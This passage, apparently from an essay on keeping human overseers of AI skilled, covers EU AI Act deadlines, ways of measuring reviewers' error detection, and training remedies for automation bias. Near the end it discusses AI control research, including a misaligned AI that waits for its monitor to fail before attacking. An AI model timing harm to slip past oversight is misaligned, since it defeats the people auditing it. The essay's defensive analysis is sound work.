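None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and exam grading, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, which include many medical devices.

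Many systems will have longer to comply. A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider can go on selling new units of the same model. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) This exemption makes some sense for the machine, which stays the same, but the skill of the people who oversee it may decline. A hospital could use an unchanged program for ten years while its doctors gradually lost the ability to notice the program's mistakes.

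The amendments also weakened a duty that already applied. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Organisations now have to take measures to support such knowledge, but needn't guarantee any particular level. The change has a limited effect on oversight, because knowing how AI works is different from being able to read a mammogram. The Commission could better fill the gap by recommending regular tests of unaided performance in the guidance it has to issue on Articles 14 and 26.

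### Can a rule make things worse?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. He argues that the requirement still makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the human overseer when the algorithm harms someone.

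Part of Green's argument, in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), is that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found it frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.

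Gaube and colleagues agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do so. They reply, in effect, that organisations can design it better, so that one person doesn't have to catch everything in real time. In their example of an AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans, emergency doctors review each result, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy.

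This plan for effective oversight is untested, and Gaube and colleagues list its evaluation among the problems still to solve, so it doesn't refute Green's claim about the policies he surveyed. The two positions are still closer than they look, because Green doesn't want to abolish human judgement. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence for any human oversight they rely on, before the public approves the algorithm's adoption. I think he is right to put the burden of proof on the agencies. An organisation that names human oversight as a safeguard should be able to say what share of errors its overseers catch.

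### How to measure oversight capacity

Counting reviewers won't provide that number. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives the example of ICLR, a large AI conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by about 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%, so the average number of submissions per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

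The share of errors that people catch isn't enough either, because a reviewer can raise it by objecting to more things. Gan and Gan therefore use d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a standard measure from psychology of how well someone can tell two things apart:

d′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of good work wrongly rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(95%) is about 1.64. Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good work. Her d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. A colleague catches 90% but wrongly rejects 30%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. He catches more errors but is worse at telling them from good work. If he wrongly rejected only 5% of good work, as she does, he would catch only about 56% of errors.

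An organisation can test the same people with and without the AI. In Gan and Gan's illustration, staff who wrongly reject 5% of good work catch 50% of errors alone and 91.1% with an automated checker, which raises their d′ from 1.645 to 2.993. The squares of d′ add for independent evidence, so the checker contributes the difference between 8.96 and 2.71, which is 6.25. Untrained people would supply 0.25 of the remaining 2.71, and skill supplies the other 2.46.

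The third step is to score the checker alone. If it would get 9 on the same scale but adds only 6.25 when people use it, some of its value is being lost. People may be ignoring its good advice, deferring to its bad advice, or relying on the same evidence it uses. Some information is also lost if the checker reports only "pass" or "fail". If the checker's own score falls on new cases, it has begun to fail, even if no one has declared an outage.

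These tests need many cases. With 100 errors and 100 pieces of good work, the standard error of the squared score is about 0.8. That is precise enough to distinguish staff who score 2.71 from staff who score 8.56, the level needed to catch 90% of errors. It is far too imprecise to detect a loss of 0.37, the amount the staff in the illustration would lose in one period without practice. To detect a loss that small at twice its standard error, an organisation would have to test about 40 people before and after the period. At five minutes a case, each test would take almost 17 hours. If the organisation waited five periods, testing about three people would be enough, but staff would already have lost more than half of their skill.

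### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The most studied remedy for automation bias is to make people think before they see what the AI recommends. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These three designs significantly reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, but people disliked the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

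A later test on professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional opinion first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. So answering first may partly replace one mistake, accepting wrong advice, with another, rejecting correct advice. Surprisingly, it did not slow the radiologists down. Answering first also didn't stop the physicians in Chanda's study from giving up some of their correct answers.

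Even so, deciding first gives people practice at the whole task and leaves a record of their unaided answers, which the organisation can score once the truth is known. These experiments didn't measure those benefits, and no other available method both maintains the skill and measures it. But deciding first is impractical when the AI does a week's work overnight, because it would use up most of the time the AI saved.

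### Planted errors

Airport screeners have long had to search for weapons they almost never find. Security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. This might help because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

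In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects as well as before (their d′ hadn't fallen) but were more reluctant to report one. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback worked. People then kept reporting properly for a while, even though targets were rare again.

Planted errors therefore work well for reviewers who have stopped expecting mistakes, but poorly for those who no longer recognise them. They add fairly little work. If an AI makes one error in 1,000 outputs and the employer adds 50 outputs with planted errors to every 1,000, reviewers will see an error about once in 20 outputs and do 5% more checking. Somebody also has to create the errors and make sure that none reaches a customer. Gan and Gan warn that the results show only how well people detect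 the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

### Simulation and work without AI

Training on simulated cases has the largest measured effects. McGaghie and colleagues (2011) pooled 14 studies that compared traditional medical training with simulation that included repeated, closely supervised practice. Trainees taught by simulation did better by about two standard deviations on average (a correlation of 0.71).

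Simulated practice can also pay for itself. Cohen and colleagues (2010) studied a hospital that spent about $112,000 a year on simulated practice at inserting tubes into large veins. They estimated that the training prevented about ten infections in the first year, at roughly $82,000 each, saving the hospital about $700,000 after the cost of the training. The study compared one hospital before and after the training, so other improvements may have contributed.

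These results are for procedures that trainees can break into steps, each with a known right way to do it, unlike noticing what is missing from a contract. But many offices could use their archives as a cheap substitute for a simulator. A bank could give its staff old loan applications, including some that the AI got wrong, and compare their decisions with what happened to the loans. These cases would cover only the past, so the bank would have to keep adding new ones.

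Another option is to switch the AI off for some of the real work. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. Doing the engine task by hand for ten minutes, halfway through the second of three half-hour sessions, helped them notice significantly more of the automation's later failures. This is evidence about attention during one experiment, though, and doesn't show that manual work preserves a skill for years.

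The colonoscopy studies covered longer periods. Doctors in both Poland and Japan regularly worked without AI, but their unaided detection fell only in Poland. If the decline in Poland was a real loss of skill, doing almost half of the work unaided did not prevent it. If it wasn't, the studies give little reason to think the doctors needed unaided work to keep their skill.

This practice would put some patients at risk. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, as in the trials that Zhou cites, doctors at a hospital that switched it off for one colonoscopy in ten would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per thousand. It would be safer for the doctor to examine the bowel unaided and then look again with the AI on, but this would take longer. Radiologists could do this easily because they read stored images.

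### Staged access for trainees

An employer could try to prevent never-skilling by keeping AI from beginners until they can do the work without it. The evidence for this is indirect. The Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in exams, but trainee endoscopists who learned with AI did better work later, which counts against a blanket ban.

Pocket calculators have a longer record. In 1986, Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved the average student's pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, when sustained use seemed to hold those skills back. That would fit the idea that a tool does most harm while people are still learning the basics, but one exception among many grades could be a coincidence.

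The drawback is that the employer pays for slower work, and a firm that already hesitates to hire beginners may hire even fewer of them. Restricting AI only in the tasks that teach the most may be enough. A junior programmer could be allowed to use AI for routine code but required to find bugs without it, since using AI hurt developers' debugging skills the most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

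All these remedies take time, so an organisation that begins training people only when its AI fails will be too late for the first decisions. Gan and Gan show how large a reserve of skill it needs. Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts on the day of the failure begins to help four periods later.

| Period after the failure | Starting at 1 | Starting at 1.372 |
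|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

Staff who start with exactly enough skill have enough for only the first of the four decisions. To have enough for the last one, they need to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372, times the required skill. If they lost 15% of their skill each period instead of 10%, they would need 1.63 times. If the loss stayed at 10% but training took eight periods instead of four, they would need 2.09 times.

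To catch 90% of errors while wrongly rejecting 5% of good work, the staff in the earlier illustration need a skill level of 8.31, measured as squared d′. To be sure of still having that level in period 3, they need a reserve that puts them at 11.4 on the day the checker fails, when they would catch about 96% of errors, but their level is 2.46.

The calculation assumes that people get no useful practice during the interruption, which is probably too pessimistic because they would be doing the work by hand all day. An organisation also needs a smaller reserve if trainees are due to qualify during the interruption or if the checker comes back early. It needs a larger one if staff leave, because they take their skill with them.

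### Alternatives to human skill

A large reserve of human skill may not be the cheapest protection. A second automated checker could take over if the first fails, and if it is good enough, people may need no special skill. But it has to be independent of the first, because the two could otherwise share blind spots or, if they run on the same cloud service, go down together.

Overseers can also judge work more strictly for a while. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the staff who relied on the strongest checker catch 21.5% of errors when it first fails. If they accept rejecting 20% of good work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6%, and the skill needed to catch 90% falls by about half, from 8.31 to 4.26. But they also reject 150 more of every thousand good outputs. Clearing these at half an hour each would take 75 extra hours, which may be tolerable for a week but not for a year.

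Stricter checking helps much less when almost no attacks can be allowed through. Research on AI control looks for ways to use AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm. In this research, a trusted but weaker model often selects suspicious outputs for people to audit. Safety calculations tend to assume that an audit always exposes an attack. Gan and Gan point out that safety actually depends on the auditors' skill, which can decline while the model and the number of audits stay the same. An AI that wanted to cause harm could also wait for the checker to fail. Catching 99% of attacks at that moment would take 6.3 times the skill of the staff in the middle example, or about four times if they accepted the higher rate of false alarms.

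In that situation it is probably better to stop using the AI than to rely on people. Article 26 will similarly require deployers in Europe to suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights. But suspending the AI helps only if the work can wait or somebody else can do it. A hospital whose software breaks down can usually wait a week to read a routine mammogram, but not to read the scan of a patient who may be having a stroke.
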